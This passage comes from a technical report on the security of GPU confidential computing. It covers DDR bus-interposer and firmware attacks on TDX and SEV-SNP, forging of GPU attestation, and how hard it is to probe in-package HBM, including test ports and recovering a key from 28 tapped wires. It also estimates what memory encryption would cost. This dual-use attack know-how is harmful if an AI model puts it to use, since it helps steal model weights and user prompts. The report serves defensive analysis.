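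SEV-SNP has also been broken without physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) uses malicious motherboard firmware to misdirect the writes that set up SEV-SNP's page-ownership table. The attacker can then read and change CVM memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes a second software-only attack with the same results, which redirects the reads and writes of AMD's security processor to a device that the attacker controls.

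### How a key stolen from the CPU undoes GPU attestation

GPU attestation can fail even when nobody has touched the GPU. A user who rents a GPU in CC mode relies on two attestation reports, one from the CPU about the CVM and one from the GPU about itself.

An attacker who has Intel's key can start an ordinary virtual machine, which the host can read, and sign a report that describes it as a genuine TDX CVM. For the second report, which comes from the GPU, Chuang and colleagues took a valid one from a different computer and presented it as their own. They demonstrated this on dstack, a tool from Phala for running applications in TDX. A notebook server and a chat front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The attacker could have read any prompts sent by a user who trusted those reports.

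The borrowed report passed, so none of dstack's checks can have tied the GPU to a particular CVM. Tying them together would help but would not be enough, because an attacker could connect the fake CVM to a real GPU in CC mode, whose report would then be accurate. The fake CVM would hold the session key and the plaintext, so the GPU's memory protection would not keep the data from the attacker. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as calling CVMs the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing.

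The damage can also extend beyond the server that the attacker opened. One stolen key can sign reports for any CPU, so the user's data may go to a machine that has never had a bus interposer in it. A well-guarded data centre therefore doesn't protect users who can't tell whether they are connected to it.

### AMD's and Intel's replies

AMD and Intel say that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models, and they don't dispute the results. In its reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation. Intel gave a similar answer on WireTap and Battering RAM, referred to its 2021 paper, and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this position to DDR5, and SC Media reports that both companies said the same about DDRop.

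Intel had published the limits of its encryption years before anyone exploited them. Chuang and colleagues object to how people use the technology. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. These networks most need to guard against the machines' owners, who can open the case at any time. Cloud customers are better off because a technician who attaches a bus interposer risks being caught, but many of them chose confidential computing so that they would not have to trust the provider's staff.

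The replies also conflict with NVIDIA's goal that an attacker with a bus interposer on DDR memory should learn nothing. NVIDIA can't achieve this by itself when the host CPU comes from Intel or AMD, because those companies make the memory encryption engines, and neither claims that its engine meets the goal. TEE.fail showed that the engines don't meet it on Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6, or on AMD's Zen 5. The user of a GPU in CC mode therefore gets the CPU maker's weaker guarantee while weights and prompts are in the CVM.

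A quick fix is unlikely. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing CPUs. It recommends the TDX mode that uses MACs to counter aliasing attacks, and suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of machines they control so that users know whose building holds their data. Some blockchain networks have begun to require similar proof of location. Such proof would make forged attestation reports less useful, but it relies on the operator's physical security, so users would again have to trust the operator.

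### What unencrypted modules would have meant

Without encryption on the modules, the same equipment would have done far more damage. Anyone with WireTap's or TEE.fail's bus interposer could have read weights, prompts and attestation keys directly as they crossed the watched channel, without building a dictionary. An active attacker could have written any value they liked, instead of reusing old ciphertext or hoping that random bits came out right. Even a thief with an unplugged module could have recovered some data.

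Encryption also protects model weights better than signing keys. A dictionary attack works on signing keys because the program picks from a small set of known values. A 16-byte block of model weights typically holds eight 16-bit numbers, so the number of possible blocks is enormous. The weights also don't change while the model runs, which leaves an eavesdropper very little to match. An attacker would do better to steal an attestation key and wait for the model's owner to send the weights.

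The BadRAM slides list two principled remedies. One is strong cryptography, which De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is highly integrated memory, which is inflexible and limited in size. The H100 relies on highly integrated memory alone, since its HBM sits unencrypted inside the package.

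## How hard is it to probe high-bandwidth memory inside the package?

To read HBM traffic, an attacker has to make contact with a wire while the GPU keeps running, then repeat this with enough wires to learn something useful. Gu and colleagues expect most attempts to fail at the first step. They write that dense wiring and protective layers make probing difficult and risky, "with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon". NVIDIA's argument for plaintext HBM relies on this premise without stating it. Gu and colleagues cite no probing attempts as support, so the best available evidence is the geometry of the package and what engineers have managed with similar chips.

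### The size and number of the wires

At the bottom of each HBM stack is a base die, which handles the connection to the GPU. Tiny solder joints called microbumps attach the base die to the silicon interposer. In JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), a standard from the second generation of HBM, the microbumps are 25 µm wide and as little as 55 µm apart from centre to centre. A human hair is about 70 µm thick. (JEDEC is the industry body that sets memory standards.)

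The contacts in a package are spaced further apart towards the outside. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging chips within a package, gives typical spacings of 30 to 60 µm for microbumps, 150 to 200 µm for the contacts joining the silicon interposer to the substrate, and 500 to 1,000 µm for those joining the substrate to the circuit board. An amateur with a soldering iron can work on contacts as widely spaced as those at the circuit board, but HBM data never reaches them. According to Micron, which makes HBM, all the interface signals run through the silicon interposer "in very tiny traces".

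NVIDIA doesn't publish the dimensions of those traces, but *Occamy* (2025) reports them for an academic processor with two HBM2E stacks. Its traces are 2.5 µm wide, 4.1 µm apart from centre to centre and less than 4.9 mm long. They fill almost all of the space on their layers, and grounded metal on the layers in between shields the signals from interference. A probe would have to get past this shielding to reach the deeper traces, and then touch one without shorting it to its neighbour less than 2 µm away.

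| | DDR5 server module | HBM3 stack | HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wires | 64, plus 16 for error correction | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Channels | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Typical speed per wire | 4.8 to 6.4 Gb/s | Up to 6.4 Gb/s | Up to 8 Gb/s |
| Spacing of contacts | 850 µm | Tens of µm | Tens of µm |
| Location of wires | Circuit board and socket | Silicon interposer | Silicon interposer |

The HBM3 speed comes from Mujtaba's *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 High Bandwidth Memory Standard*, and the HBM4 figures come from StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025). Products can exceed the standards. Siemens (2026) gives 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s as typical for HBM3E, an improved version of HBM3, and *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) mentions a recent HBM4 stack that reaches 13 Gb/s.

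A single HBM3 wire is no faster than a DDR5 wire. HBM gets its bandwidth from having 16 times as many data wires, so equipment that can record one DDR5 wire at full speed could probably record one HBM3 wire too. HBM is harder to probe because it is difficult to get the signal out of the package.

A GPU also has several stacks. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes 36 GB stacks, and the B300 has 288 GB of HBM, so it must have eight stacks and 8,192 data wires. NVIDIA doesn't state how many stacks Rubin has, but it does specify 288 GB in stacks of 12 memory dies. Flaherty's *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* gives two possible die sizes, 24 and 32 Gbit, so Rubin has either eight stacks of 36 GB or six of 48 GB. To reach Rubin's 22 TB/s, each wire would have to run at 14.3 Gb/s with six stacks but only 10.7 Gb/s with eight. Eight stacks are therefore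 more likely, which would give Rubin 16,384 data wires.

### Opening the package

The table below compares the ways to reach the memory. The times and risks are rough judgements based on work with other chips, since neither NVIDIA nor Gu and colleagues give figures.

| Route | Equipment | Time | Risk to the GPU | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the lid | Heat and hand tools | Hours | Low to moderate | HBM packages |
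| Thinning the silicon | Precision grinder | Days | High | Other chips |
| Microprobing, with ion-beam editing | Ion-beam workstation, probe station | Weeks to months | Very high | Other chips; bare HBM stacks |
| Optical probing | Infrared laser microscope | Weeks to months | Moderate to high | Other chips |
| X-ray imaging | 3D X-ray microscope | Hours to days | Low | HBM-like test stacks, structure only |
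| Vendor test port | Adapter and confidential documentation | Unknown | Low | HBM, for factory testing |
| Reading leftover charge | Cooling, and a way to read the stack | Seconds to minutes | High if the stack comes off | Ordinary memory modules |

Removing the lid is relatively easy, but it doesn't expose the wires. The GPU die lies face down, so the attacker sees its blank back and the tops of the memory stacks, while the wires run underneath. Teardown laboratories such as TechInsights examine the internal structure of HBM packages, but unlike an attacker, they don't need the GPU to work afterwards.

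An attacker who wants to read live data needs the package to keep working, which rules out the simplest ways of digging into it. Power reaches the stacks from below, through the substrate and the silicon interposer, so grinding away the underside also cuts the supply. From above, a GPU die or a memory stack covers most of each wire. The memory dies are only 30 to 50 µm thick, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, so they crack easily.

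### Microprobing

Microprobing means placing a fine needle on a wire inside a chip. If the wire is too small or too deep, an attacker can first use a focused ion beam to cut down to it and deposit metal that connects it to a larger pad above. Wang and Oswald class microprobing and chip modification as invasive attacks, which need the deepest physical access. Attackers have used both on smartcards for decades. But smartcard chips are small and slow and use very little power, whereas an H100 can draw 700 watts.

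The best evidence that HBM's contacts can be physically touched comes from factory testing. *Verification of HBM through Direct Probing on MicroBumps* (Loranger and Moon, 2016) reports results from probes placed directly on the microbumps. Loranger worked for the probe maker FormFactor and Moon for SK hynix, which makes HBM. *Verification of Singulated HBM2 stacks with a KGS Test Cell* (Armstrong, Kiyokawa and Nhin, 2017) describes a probe card for bumps less than 60 µm apart and compares simulated with measured signals at 2 Gb/s.

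These teams probed bare stacks, whose bumps faced outwards. Once a manufacturer solders the stack to the silicon interposer, the bumps sit between two pieces of silicon. Synopsys, a chip-design company, describes a product with about 1,700 HBM interface bumps. Its engineers found the bumps too numerous and close together to probe even before assembly, and could not reach them afterwards.

The engineers' experience is an imperfect guide to an attacker's chances. A factory has to touch all the bumps quickly and still be able to sell the stack afterwards. An attacker might need only a few wires and could spend months on them, but would have to reach them inside a finished GPU.

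Touching the wire also changes the signal, because the needle and its cable add an electrical load. The driver circuits are not designed for that load, since they only have to send a signal across a few millimetres of interposer. Engineers who test HBM struggle with the same problem. Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* says that "every millimeter of probe-card metal affects timing", as well as noise and the margin for telling a 0 from a 1. An attacker could reduce the load with a tiny amplifier close to the wire, but that would take more ion-beam work.

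A probing mistake won't necessarily destroy the GPU. The 2015 high-bandwidth memory standard gives each channel eight spare data wires, and the GPU can reroute signals around a broken wire. The GPU would be less likely to survive damage to the power supply, the clock or a die.

### Optical probing and X-rays

Optical probing reads a chip's transistors instead of its wires. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can shine through the back of a die onto the transistors. The reflection changes very slightly as a transistor switches. Researchers have recovered keys from FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) by measuring these changes over many repetitions.

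The back of the GPU die faces up, which suits this method. But the GPU sheds most of its heat through that surface, so the attacker would have to replace the cooler with something that lets the laser through. The light has a wavelength of about 1 µm, so the beam covers many of the GPU's smallest transistors at once. The circuits that drive the HBM wires are much larger and probably easier to pick out. The GPU reads the same weights again and again, which would provide the repetitions, but the attacker would have to align the recordings precisely.

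X-ray images could show an attacker where the wires run, but they don't show the electric charge that represents stored data, so they are useful only for preparation. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes using a 3D X-ray microscope to find gaps and misaligned joints, without cutting anything open, in test stacks built to imitate HBM, with 20 µm bumps at a spacing of 40 µm.

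None of the HBM work described so far captured live data from a running GPU. The factories probed bare stacks, the teardown laboratory studied structure, and the X-ray images came from test stacks. A government laboratory or a chip maker may have done it but would have little reason to publish the result.

### Test ports on the base die

HBM makers need to test stacks that they can no longer touch, so the standard provides two test ports. An attacker who could use either port wouldn't have to probe the wires.

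The direct access port lets the memory maker reach a stack without going through the GPU. In the 2015 standard, JEDEC requires the port's 60 pins to connect to pins on the outside of the package, although a GPU with several stacks can bring out a smaller set and share some of them. Synopsys confirms that the memory maker can use the port to test and diagnose the memory cells after assembly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4* includes direct access ports in its description of a typical base die, so the port is not limited to early HBM.

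It is unclear what an outsider could do with the port, because each memory maker decides what its pins do. A memory test normally overwrites the cells with known patterns, so someone who can test the cells can't necessarily read what they held before.

The standard also lets the GPU lock the port. Neither a reset nor a later command can then reopen it, and the lock lasts until the memory loses power, which also stops the refresh that preserves the data. If NVIDIA's firmware sets the lock before any secrets arrive, this route is probably closed on a running GPU. NVIDIA's public documents don't make clear whether the firmware does this, or which of the pins NVIDIA connects. NVIDIA could easily clarify this, and an attacker with a stolen data sheet might find out for much less than the price of an ion-beam workstation.

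The other port follows IEEE 1500, a general standard for testing parts of a chip. It connects the stack to the GPU die, so an attacker would first need control of the GPU's firmware or of circuits on the die. The instructions that JEDEC defined in 2015 check connections, run memory tests, make repairs and report the temperature. None simply reads out stored data, but JEDEC lets memory makers define half of the instruction codes. HBM3 still has the port, as Synopsys notes in its description of HBM3's error reports.

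The IEEE 1500 port is far slower than the memory bus, but its low speed would not protect the data. In the 2015 standard, the port runs at up to 50 MHz and has one output wire for each of the eight channels, which gives at most 50 MB/s. If a memory maker's private instructions included a way to dump the contents, copying 8 GB at that rate would take less than three minutes.

### Leftover charge

A DRAM cell stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it regularly. JEDEC sets the interval at 32 ms, short enough for the leakiest cells in a hot chip. Most cells keep their data much longer than that, even without power and especially in the cold, so a thief can unplug a memory module and read it in another machine.

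Doing the same with HBM would be much harder because the stack is soldered in place. The solder melts at more than 200 °C, and heat makes the stored charge leak faster, so desoldering the stack erases its data. Cutting the stack out cold would probably break it. Even with an intact stack, the attacker would need something like a factory probe card to read it, and would have to connect the card within seconds or minutes.

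An attacker could instead leave the stack in place, cut the power briefly and use the GPU to read the memory after it restarts. This makes the firmware's memory wipe at reset important.

### What a tapped wire reveals

If an attacker taps a wire in a B300 holding 100 GB of 16-bit model weights, the way the GPU spreads addresses over its memory channels determines how much of the model crosses that wire.

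Each HBM channel can access only its own memory cells. Reading a block of weights from a single channel would use only a small fraction of the GPU's full memory bandwidth, so designers spread consecutive addresses across all the channels. We assume that the B300 spreads the weights evenly.

| What the attacker taps | Data wires | Share of the model | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wire | 1 | 0.012% | 12 MB |
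| One channel | 64 | 0.78% | 0.78 GB |
| One stack | 1,024 | 12.5% | 12.5 GB |
| All eight stacks | 8,192 | 100% | 100 GB |

The 12 MB from a single wire doesn't contain a single complete weight. In HBM3, each channel is split into two pseudo-channels, each with 32 data wires. Synopsys explains that a pseudo-channel delivers 32 bytes per access in eight steps of 4 bytes. Each step carries two 16-bit weights, so if the memory controller doesn't rearrange the bits, a given wire always carries the same bit of every second weight, for example its sign. The attacker would get one of the 16 bits from one in every 512 weights.

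That could be enough to confirm that the GPU is running a particular public model, because the attacker could compare the bits with a copy. It would be useless for stealing a secret model.

An attacker who taps a whole channel gets intact individual weights, but less than 1% of the model's total, in scattered 32-byte pieces. To put the pieces in order, the attacker also needs the addresses, which travel on separate wires (the 2015 standard has 14 per channel for commands and addresses). The attacker would then have to work out how the GPU maps addresses to channels, which each GPU maker decides for itself. Even tapping a whole stack yields only an eighth of the model, which is not enough to run it.

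Once the wires are tapped, recording the weights would take little time. A B300 reads its memory at about 8 TB/s, so if the model uses all its weights for every word it generates, the full 100 GB crosses the wires in about 13 ms. The attacker could also tap the wires in groups, on one GPU or on several that run the same model, but covering all of them would still take thousands of successful contacts.

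### One short key

An attacker needs far less access to read a key than to read the weights. A 256-bit key, such as those protecting traffic between the CVM and the GPU, is 32 bytes long. If it's aligned in memory, the GPU reads it in a single access over the 32 data wires of one pseudo-channel.

The attacker can recover the key without probing all 32 wires. Each wire carries eight bits of the key, so probing 28 reveals 224 bits and leaves 32 unknown. An ordinary computer can quickly try the roughly 4 billion remaining keys. Probing only 16 wires would leave 128 bits unknown, and no computer could try every possible key.

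With a stolen session key, an attacker who had recorded the encrypted weights as they crossed PCIe could also decrypt them and get the whole model from 28 wires instead of 8,192.

Probing HBM can expose a key only if the key passes through it. According to Gu and colleagues, the identity key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU is accessible only to SEC2, the GPU's security microcontroller, so it should not appear there. Session keys might also stay on the GPU die, but NVIDIA doesn't publish where it keeps them. Weights cross the wires constantly, but a key might do so only once, at start-up. In that case, the attacker would have to tap the right pseudo-channel beforehand and could not read the key again to correct a misread bit.

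Keeping every key on the die would take little space and would remove the shortcut of probing the memory for keys. The weights are too large to fit on the die, but they are protected because an attacker would have to probe many wires to read them.

### Could the cost fall as it did for DDR memory?

The cost of monitoring traffic on a DDR bus fell from about $170,000 to less than $1,000 in five years, which is a reason to be cautious about calling a physical attack too expensive.

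Much of that saving depended on the socket, where an attacker can fit a board, remove it and try again. A mistake might ruin a memory module. HBM has no socket, and Electronic Design puts AI systems at tens of thousands of dollars per board, so practising on current GPUs would be expensive. TEE.fail also depended on slowing the memory bus. The GPU and NVIDIA's firmware control the HBM clock, which probably leaves an attacker less freedom to slow it.

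The cost of HBM probing could still fall for other reasons. Recording equipment keeps getting cheaper, and it works equally well on a wire from inside a package. New ion-beam workstations cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a million, but commercial laboratories rent them out by the hour. An attacker could practise on old GPUs with HBM2, which are much cheaper. Every unit of a GPU model has the same layout, so somebody has to work out where to dig only once per model.

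The cost of probing still looks unlikely to fall to $1,000 with the present design, because the DDR attacks didn't make it easier to reach wires 4 µm apart. A fall from millions of dollars to tens of thousands is easier to imagine, especially for an attack on a single key.

Changes in packaging may make some parts of probing easier. JEDEC is close to finishing the SPHBM4 standard, which lets manufacturers mount memory stacks on an ordinary package substrate instead of a silicon interposer. According to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, it should use 512 data signals instead of 2,048, with more widely spaced bumps. Each wire would carry four times as much data to compensate. An attacker would have fewer, larger wires to probe, but much faster signals to capture. A GPU maker that adopted SPHBM4 would have to reconsider its reasons for leaving the memory in plaintext, even though the memory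 would still be inside the package.

*Beyond Host-Side Control* compares designs that move some or all of the memory controller to the base die of the HBM stack. All of them still need a link across the silicon interposer, so there would still be wires to tap.

### Defences inside the package

Some features of HBM might reveal a probe, though that is not their purpose. The 2015 standard includes parity checks on data, commands and addresses, which detect many transmission errors. A probe that corrupted signals could trigger these checks, but one that only read the signals without disturbing them would not.

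The grounded layers in the silicon interposer of *Occamy* reduce noise in the signals. They also obstruct a probing needle, but they can't detect that someone has cut a hole in them. Smartcard makers solved this problem with an active shield, a mesh of fine wires above the circuits that carries a changing signal. If someone cuts a wire, the chip detects the break and erases its secrets.

A silicon interposer could contain something comparable. The usual kind has only wires, but *HexaMesh* also describes active interposers, which include transistors. Researchers have proposed using active interposers to monitor traffic between chips from different suppliers, in case one is malicious. Such a monitor would not detect a probe needle, because the needle makes no requests. Detecting it would require a sensor that can distinguish small changes in a wire's electrical load or delay from the effects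 of heat and ageing on thousands of wires.

Better defences could also conflict with testing. In slides on the security of chip packaging, IEEE (2023) notes that engineers need some access to every die in a shared package, and that flexible test methods without a secure design make vulnerabilities worse. For HBM, the easiest improvement may therefore be to lock the direct access port and disclose that it is locked. A tamper sensor in the silicon interposer would be a much bigger change, and NVIDIA doesn't mention one in its argument for leaving HBM unencrypted.

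## What would encrypting GPU memory at full speed cost?

If a GPU encrypted its HBM, an attacker who tapped the wires inside the package would record only ciphertext. NVIDIA gives no figure for the overhead, but it is easy to estimate roughly because encryption work is proportional to bandwidth.

A fully pipelined AES engine takes in a new 16-byte block every clock cycle while it is still processing earlier ones, so at 2 GHz it handles 32 GB/s. Rubin's HBM4 delivers up to 22 TB/s and would need about 690 engines. The H100, at roughly 3.35 TB/s, would need about 105. NVIDIA gives Rubin's bandwidth as 2.8 times Blackwell's, so Blackwell would need about 245.

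AES-XTS needs more engines than this because it also encrypts the address. GPUs often fetch only 32 bytes at a time, which is two AES blocks. Encrypting the address as well takes three AES operations instead of two, which raises Rubin's total to about 1,030 engines.

Even so, the engines would take up little of the chip. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block through 14 rounds, and each round uses 16 copies of a small substitution circuit with a few hundred logic gates. A generous guess for the whole pipeline is 250,000 gates per engine, or about a million transistors. The 690 engines would then have 0.7 billion transistors, 0.2% of Rubin's 336 billion. This estimate leaves out wiring, key storage and the separate decryption circuits that AES-XTS needs, but five times as many transistors would still be only 1%.

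Power is harder to estimate and could matter more. A modern circuit probably uses between 0.1 and 1 picojoule to encrypt a bit. At 22 TB/s, Rubin moves 176 trillion bits per second, so encryption would add about 18 to 176 watts. For an H100, which can draw 700 watts, it would add about 3 to 27 watts.

Encryption also delays each read. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) puts the delay from Intel's memory encryption engine at about 40 cycles, which is 20 nanoseconds at 2 GHz. A GPU can hide a delay like this because it runs thousands of threads and switches to others while some wait for data. To keep HBM4 busy during the extra 20 nanoseconds, Rubin would need another 440 KB of outstanding reads at any time. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) simulated a GPU with encrypted and authenticated memory and found that setting the cryptographic delay to zero didn't make it any faster.

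### The extra traffic from integrity and freshness

The AES engines provide only confidentiality. To detect altered or outdated data, a GPU also needs MACs, counters and usually a hash tree. These are too large to keep on the GPU die, so most designs store them in the same memory as the data, and accessing them uses bandwidth that would otherwise be available for the data.

The overhead of a MAC depends on how much data it covers. Yuan and colleagues simulated a GPU whose caches have 128-byte lines, each divided into four 32-byte sectors so that the GPU can fetch only the sectors it needs. The table shows the overhead that 8-byte MACs would add on Rubin, which has 288 GB of HBM4.

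| Data covered by each MAC | Extra traffic | Bandwidth left for data | Memory left for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 25% | 17.6 TB/s | 230 GB |
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 19.6 TB/s | 256 GB |
| 128 bytes | 6.25% | 20.7 TB/s | 271 GB |

These figures assume that the GPU uses every MAC it fetches, but the smallest read is a 32-byte sector, which contains four 8-byte MACs. If a program jumps around in memory, the GPU may read 32 bytes of data, 32 bytes of MACs to get the one it needs, and another 32 bytes to get a counter. That triples the traffic before the GPU has checked any part of the hash tree. *Plutus* (2023), another proposal for protecting GPU memory, gives a consistent figure of more than 200% extra bandwidth for irregular access.

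Using one MAC for each 128-byte line has a different drawback. Checking the MAC requires the whole line, so the GPU has to fetch all four sectors even if the program needs only one.

Yuan and colleagues simulated a GPU with a memory protection design taken directly from CPUs. The GPU lost about 59% of its speed on average, and 91% on the worst benchmark. When they gave it an unlimited on-chip cache for MACs, counters and tree nodes, the average loss fell to 13%. Most of the slowdown therefore came from fetching this security metadata rather than from the cryptography.

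### Ways to fetch less metadata

PSSM reduces this traffic by changing how the GPU organises its counters. A GPU spreads neighbouring addresses across memory partitions, each with its own controller. In a CPU-style design, one block of counters covers 128 consecutive blocks of data. The simulated GPU scatters those data blocks over 32 partitions, so each partition has to fetch its own copy of the same counters. PSSM instead numbers the data within each partition, which gives every partition its own counters and hash tree.

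PSSM also changes the layout of the counters. To save space, each counter consists of a short part for one data block and a longer part that many blocks share. The CPU layout stores the shared part in the first sector of a line, so the GPU often has to read two sectors to put together one counter. PSSM puts a shared part in every sector.

With these changes, the average loss fell from 59% to 16.8%, using 4-byte MACs that each cover 128 bytes. With 8-byte MACs, the loss was 19.1%, or 42% if every 32-byte sector had its own 8-byte MAC. A random change to the data has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing a 4-byte check. Yuan and colleagues consider this safe enough, partly because most GPU programs finish quickly and each run uses a new key. That reason is weaker for a language model server, which may run for weeks. They also assume that the GPU reboots after a failed check, which would leave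 an attacker with few attempts even on such a server.

*Common Counters* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2021) exploits the fact that GPU programs often write evenly across large areas of memory. For example, the GPU copies model weights into memory once and then only reads them, so their counters all have the same value and there is little point in fetching them one by one.

The design keeps up to 15 common counter values on the chip. A map in memory uses four bits for each 128 KB segment of data to record which value applies, if any. 128 bytes of this map cover 32 MB of data, while 128 bytes of ordinary counters cover 16 KB. When a program writes to a segment, the GPU returns to that segment's ordinary counters. Once the program finishes, the GPU checks whether those counters all match again.

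Na and colleagues traced memory accesses on real GPUs to see how often writes are spread evenly across a chunk of memory. In both their benchmarks and a set of seven larger applications, including two image-recognition networks, every part of the chunk had received the same number of writes in about 60% of 32 KB chunks. With 2 MB chunks, the share fell below 30%.

In simulation, the average slowdown was 2.9% with common counters, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier counter design. Both figures assume that the MACs are stored in the memory's error-correction chip, where they add no traffic. HBM has no separate chip for this, so a designer would have to fit the MACs into the stack's own check bits and might have to give up some error correction.

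Plutus instead aims to reduce MAC fetches. It uses value locality: the same values tend to appear in many places in a program's data. With a suitable cipher, a tampered block decrypts to random bits, so a block that decrypts to familiar values is very unlikely to be a forgery. The GPU could accept such a block without fetching its MAC.

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) avoids storing counters in memory. It is designed for accelerators that do one kind of job, such as running neural networks. Such a chip follows a known schedule, so it can work out how many times it has written each piece of data. For a neural network, it needs little more than one number that identifies the current model and another for the current input. It combines these numbers with a block's address to encrypt or decrypt that block.

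MgX doesn't need a hash tree because an attacker can't change numbers that never leave the chip. It also uses one MAC for each large object the accelerator moves, instead of one for each small block. On ChaiDNN, an open-source neural network accelerator from Xilinx, MgX slowed inference and training by less than 1%, while general-purpose schemes slowed them by 20% to 30%.

A GPU runs arbitrary programs, so it can't usually predict its own writes in this way. Software would have to supply the version numbers. If it gave the same number to two different pieces of data at the same address, an attacker could XOR their ciphertexts to get the XOR of the plaintexts. The compiler or library that chose the numbers would therefore have to be part of the TCB. Weights would be the easy case, since a single version number could cover the whole model until someone loads a new one.

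| Design | Hardware | Workloads | Average slowdown | What keeps it low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSSM with integrity | Simulated Volta-like GPU | 16 benchmarks | 16.8% | Short MACs, one per 128 bytes |
| PSSM, encryption only | Simulated Volta-like GPU | 16 benchmarks | 5.2% | No MACs or hash tree |
| Common counters | Simulated Pascal-like GPU | 28 benchmarks | 2.9% | MACs in the error-correction chip |
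| MgX | ChaiDNN accelerator | Neural networks | Under 1% | Known schedule of writes |

(Volta and Pascal are NVIDIA GPU generations from before Ampere.)

The 5.2% figure for encryption alone includes counter traffic. A GPU could avoid that traffic too by encrypting the data directly with AES, as AES-XTS does. *Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (2021) calls this approach promising, because GPUs tolerate the added delay well, and identifies the integrity tree as the harder problem. Direct encryption would share the weakness that bus interposers exploit in CPUs. That weakness matters little for weights but could matter more for the KV cache and any keys in HBM.

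### What the simulations leave out

PSSM and common counters were only ever simulated, using GPGPU-Sim, which imitates a GPU cycle by cycle. Yuan and colleagues modelled a GPU with 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about 4% of Rubin's. They simulated 4 million cycles of each benchmark, or about 3.5 milliseconds of running time, which is less than a B300 would need to read a 100 GB model once.

They also protected only 4 GB of memory. Each node in their hash tree covers 16 nodes below it, so a tree for Rubin's 288 GB would need about two more levels. The GPU would then have to fetch more metadata, unless the nodes it needs are already in its cache.

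The choice of benchmarks affects the averages too. Six of the 16 used less than 15% of the available bandwidth, so extra traffic could hardly slow them down. Language models use memory much more heavily, and NVIDIA describes text generation as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". But a model reads its weights in long, regular runs, so the GPU can use nearly all the metadata it fetches. A simulation of a current language model on a current GPU would be more informative than another average over old benchmarks.

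A performance simulator also doesn't show whether the engines would fit beside the memory controllers, how hot they would get, or whether they could run at the required clock speed. The simulated GPU has 32 partitions with one AES engine each. At 16 bytes per cycle and the simulated clock of 1,132 MHz, those engines could encrypt only 580 GB/s. A real chip with 868 GB/s of bandwidth would need 48 engines running at that rate.

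### Encryption engines in products and in the base die

NVIDIA has already solved these engineering problems for GDDR7 memory, which the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts. That GPU has much less memory bandwidth than Rubin, so it doesn't show how much overhead encryption would add for HBM4. Chip designers can license ready-made inline encryption engines from companies such as Rambus and Synopsys. A GPU maker would still have to fit hundreds of them into its design, and a vendor's throughput figure for one engine is little help in estimating the total power or heat.

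Another option is to put the encryption engines in the base die at the bottom of each HBM stack. They would encrypt data before it enters the memory dies, but the wires across the silicon interposer would still carry plaintext. To protect those wires, the GPU die would need engines as well, and it would have to share a key with the base die.

This would roughly double the number of engines, but it could remove the need for a hash tree. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues describe InvisiMem, an earlier proposal for a different type of stacked memory with logic at the bottom. The processor and the stack both count their messages and attach a MAC to each one, so either end can detect a replayed message. In simulations of DDR memory, their own design, SecDDR, was 7.8% faster on average than a channel based on InvisiMem. With HBM, the user would also have to trust the company that made the base die,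 and the GPU would need a way to check that the stack is genuine.

### LÆGIS: building on plaintext HBM

LÆGIS doesn't encrypt HBM. It treats HBM as a safe place to store metadata and uses it to speed up encrypted transfers from the CPU.

These transfers matter when a program needs more memory than the GPU has. With NVIDIA's unified virtual memory, the program can also use CPU memory, and the GPU requests pages when it needs them. In CC mode, the CPU has to encrypt each page before sending it. In tests with an H100, Yang and Jog found that the CPU encrypted only about 1.3 GB/s, even though the driver thread responsible was idle 87% of the time on average.

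The CPU can't easily use that idle time to encrypt pages in advance. Each encryption needs an initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key. The CPU and GPU derive the IV from the order of their transfers, so the CPU can't determine a page's IV until that page's turn comes.

LÆGIS gives each 2 MB block of memory its own IV and stores the IVs in a table in HBM, with a matching table on the CPU side. This lets the CPU encrypt pages in any order during its idle time. The table takes up 8 MB in each HBM stack. If the GPU stored the table in untrusted memory, it would need a hash tree to stop an attacker from restoring old IVs. Yang and Jog leave out the tree because they assume that nobody can physically attack HBM.

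In simulations using timings measured on the H100, LÆGIS ran 16 applications 2.22 times as fast on average as ordinary CC mode. When it also fetched pages more aggressively in advance, the average speedup was 2.74 times.

The design would increase the damage from a successful attack on HBM. An attacker who could restore an old IV might make the GPU reuse it to encrypt a different page before sending that page to the CPU, which would reveal the XOR of the two pages' contents. Merely reading the IVs wouldn't help, because IVs don't have to be secret. The security of traffic outside the package would therefore depend on HBM keeping the GPU's data unaltered as well as hidden.

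### CloakLM: scrambling the weights

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) assumes that an attacker may be able to read GPU memory, so it tries to make the contents hard to use. It rejects encrypting HBM because of "prohibitive overhead", but doesn't measure that overhead. The simulations of encryption without integrity protection suggest that "prohibitive" is too strong.

CloakLM is software that changes the layout of a model in three ways:

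- It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses don't reveal their place in the model.
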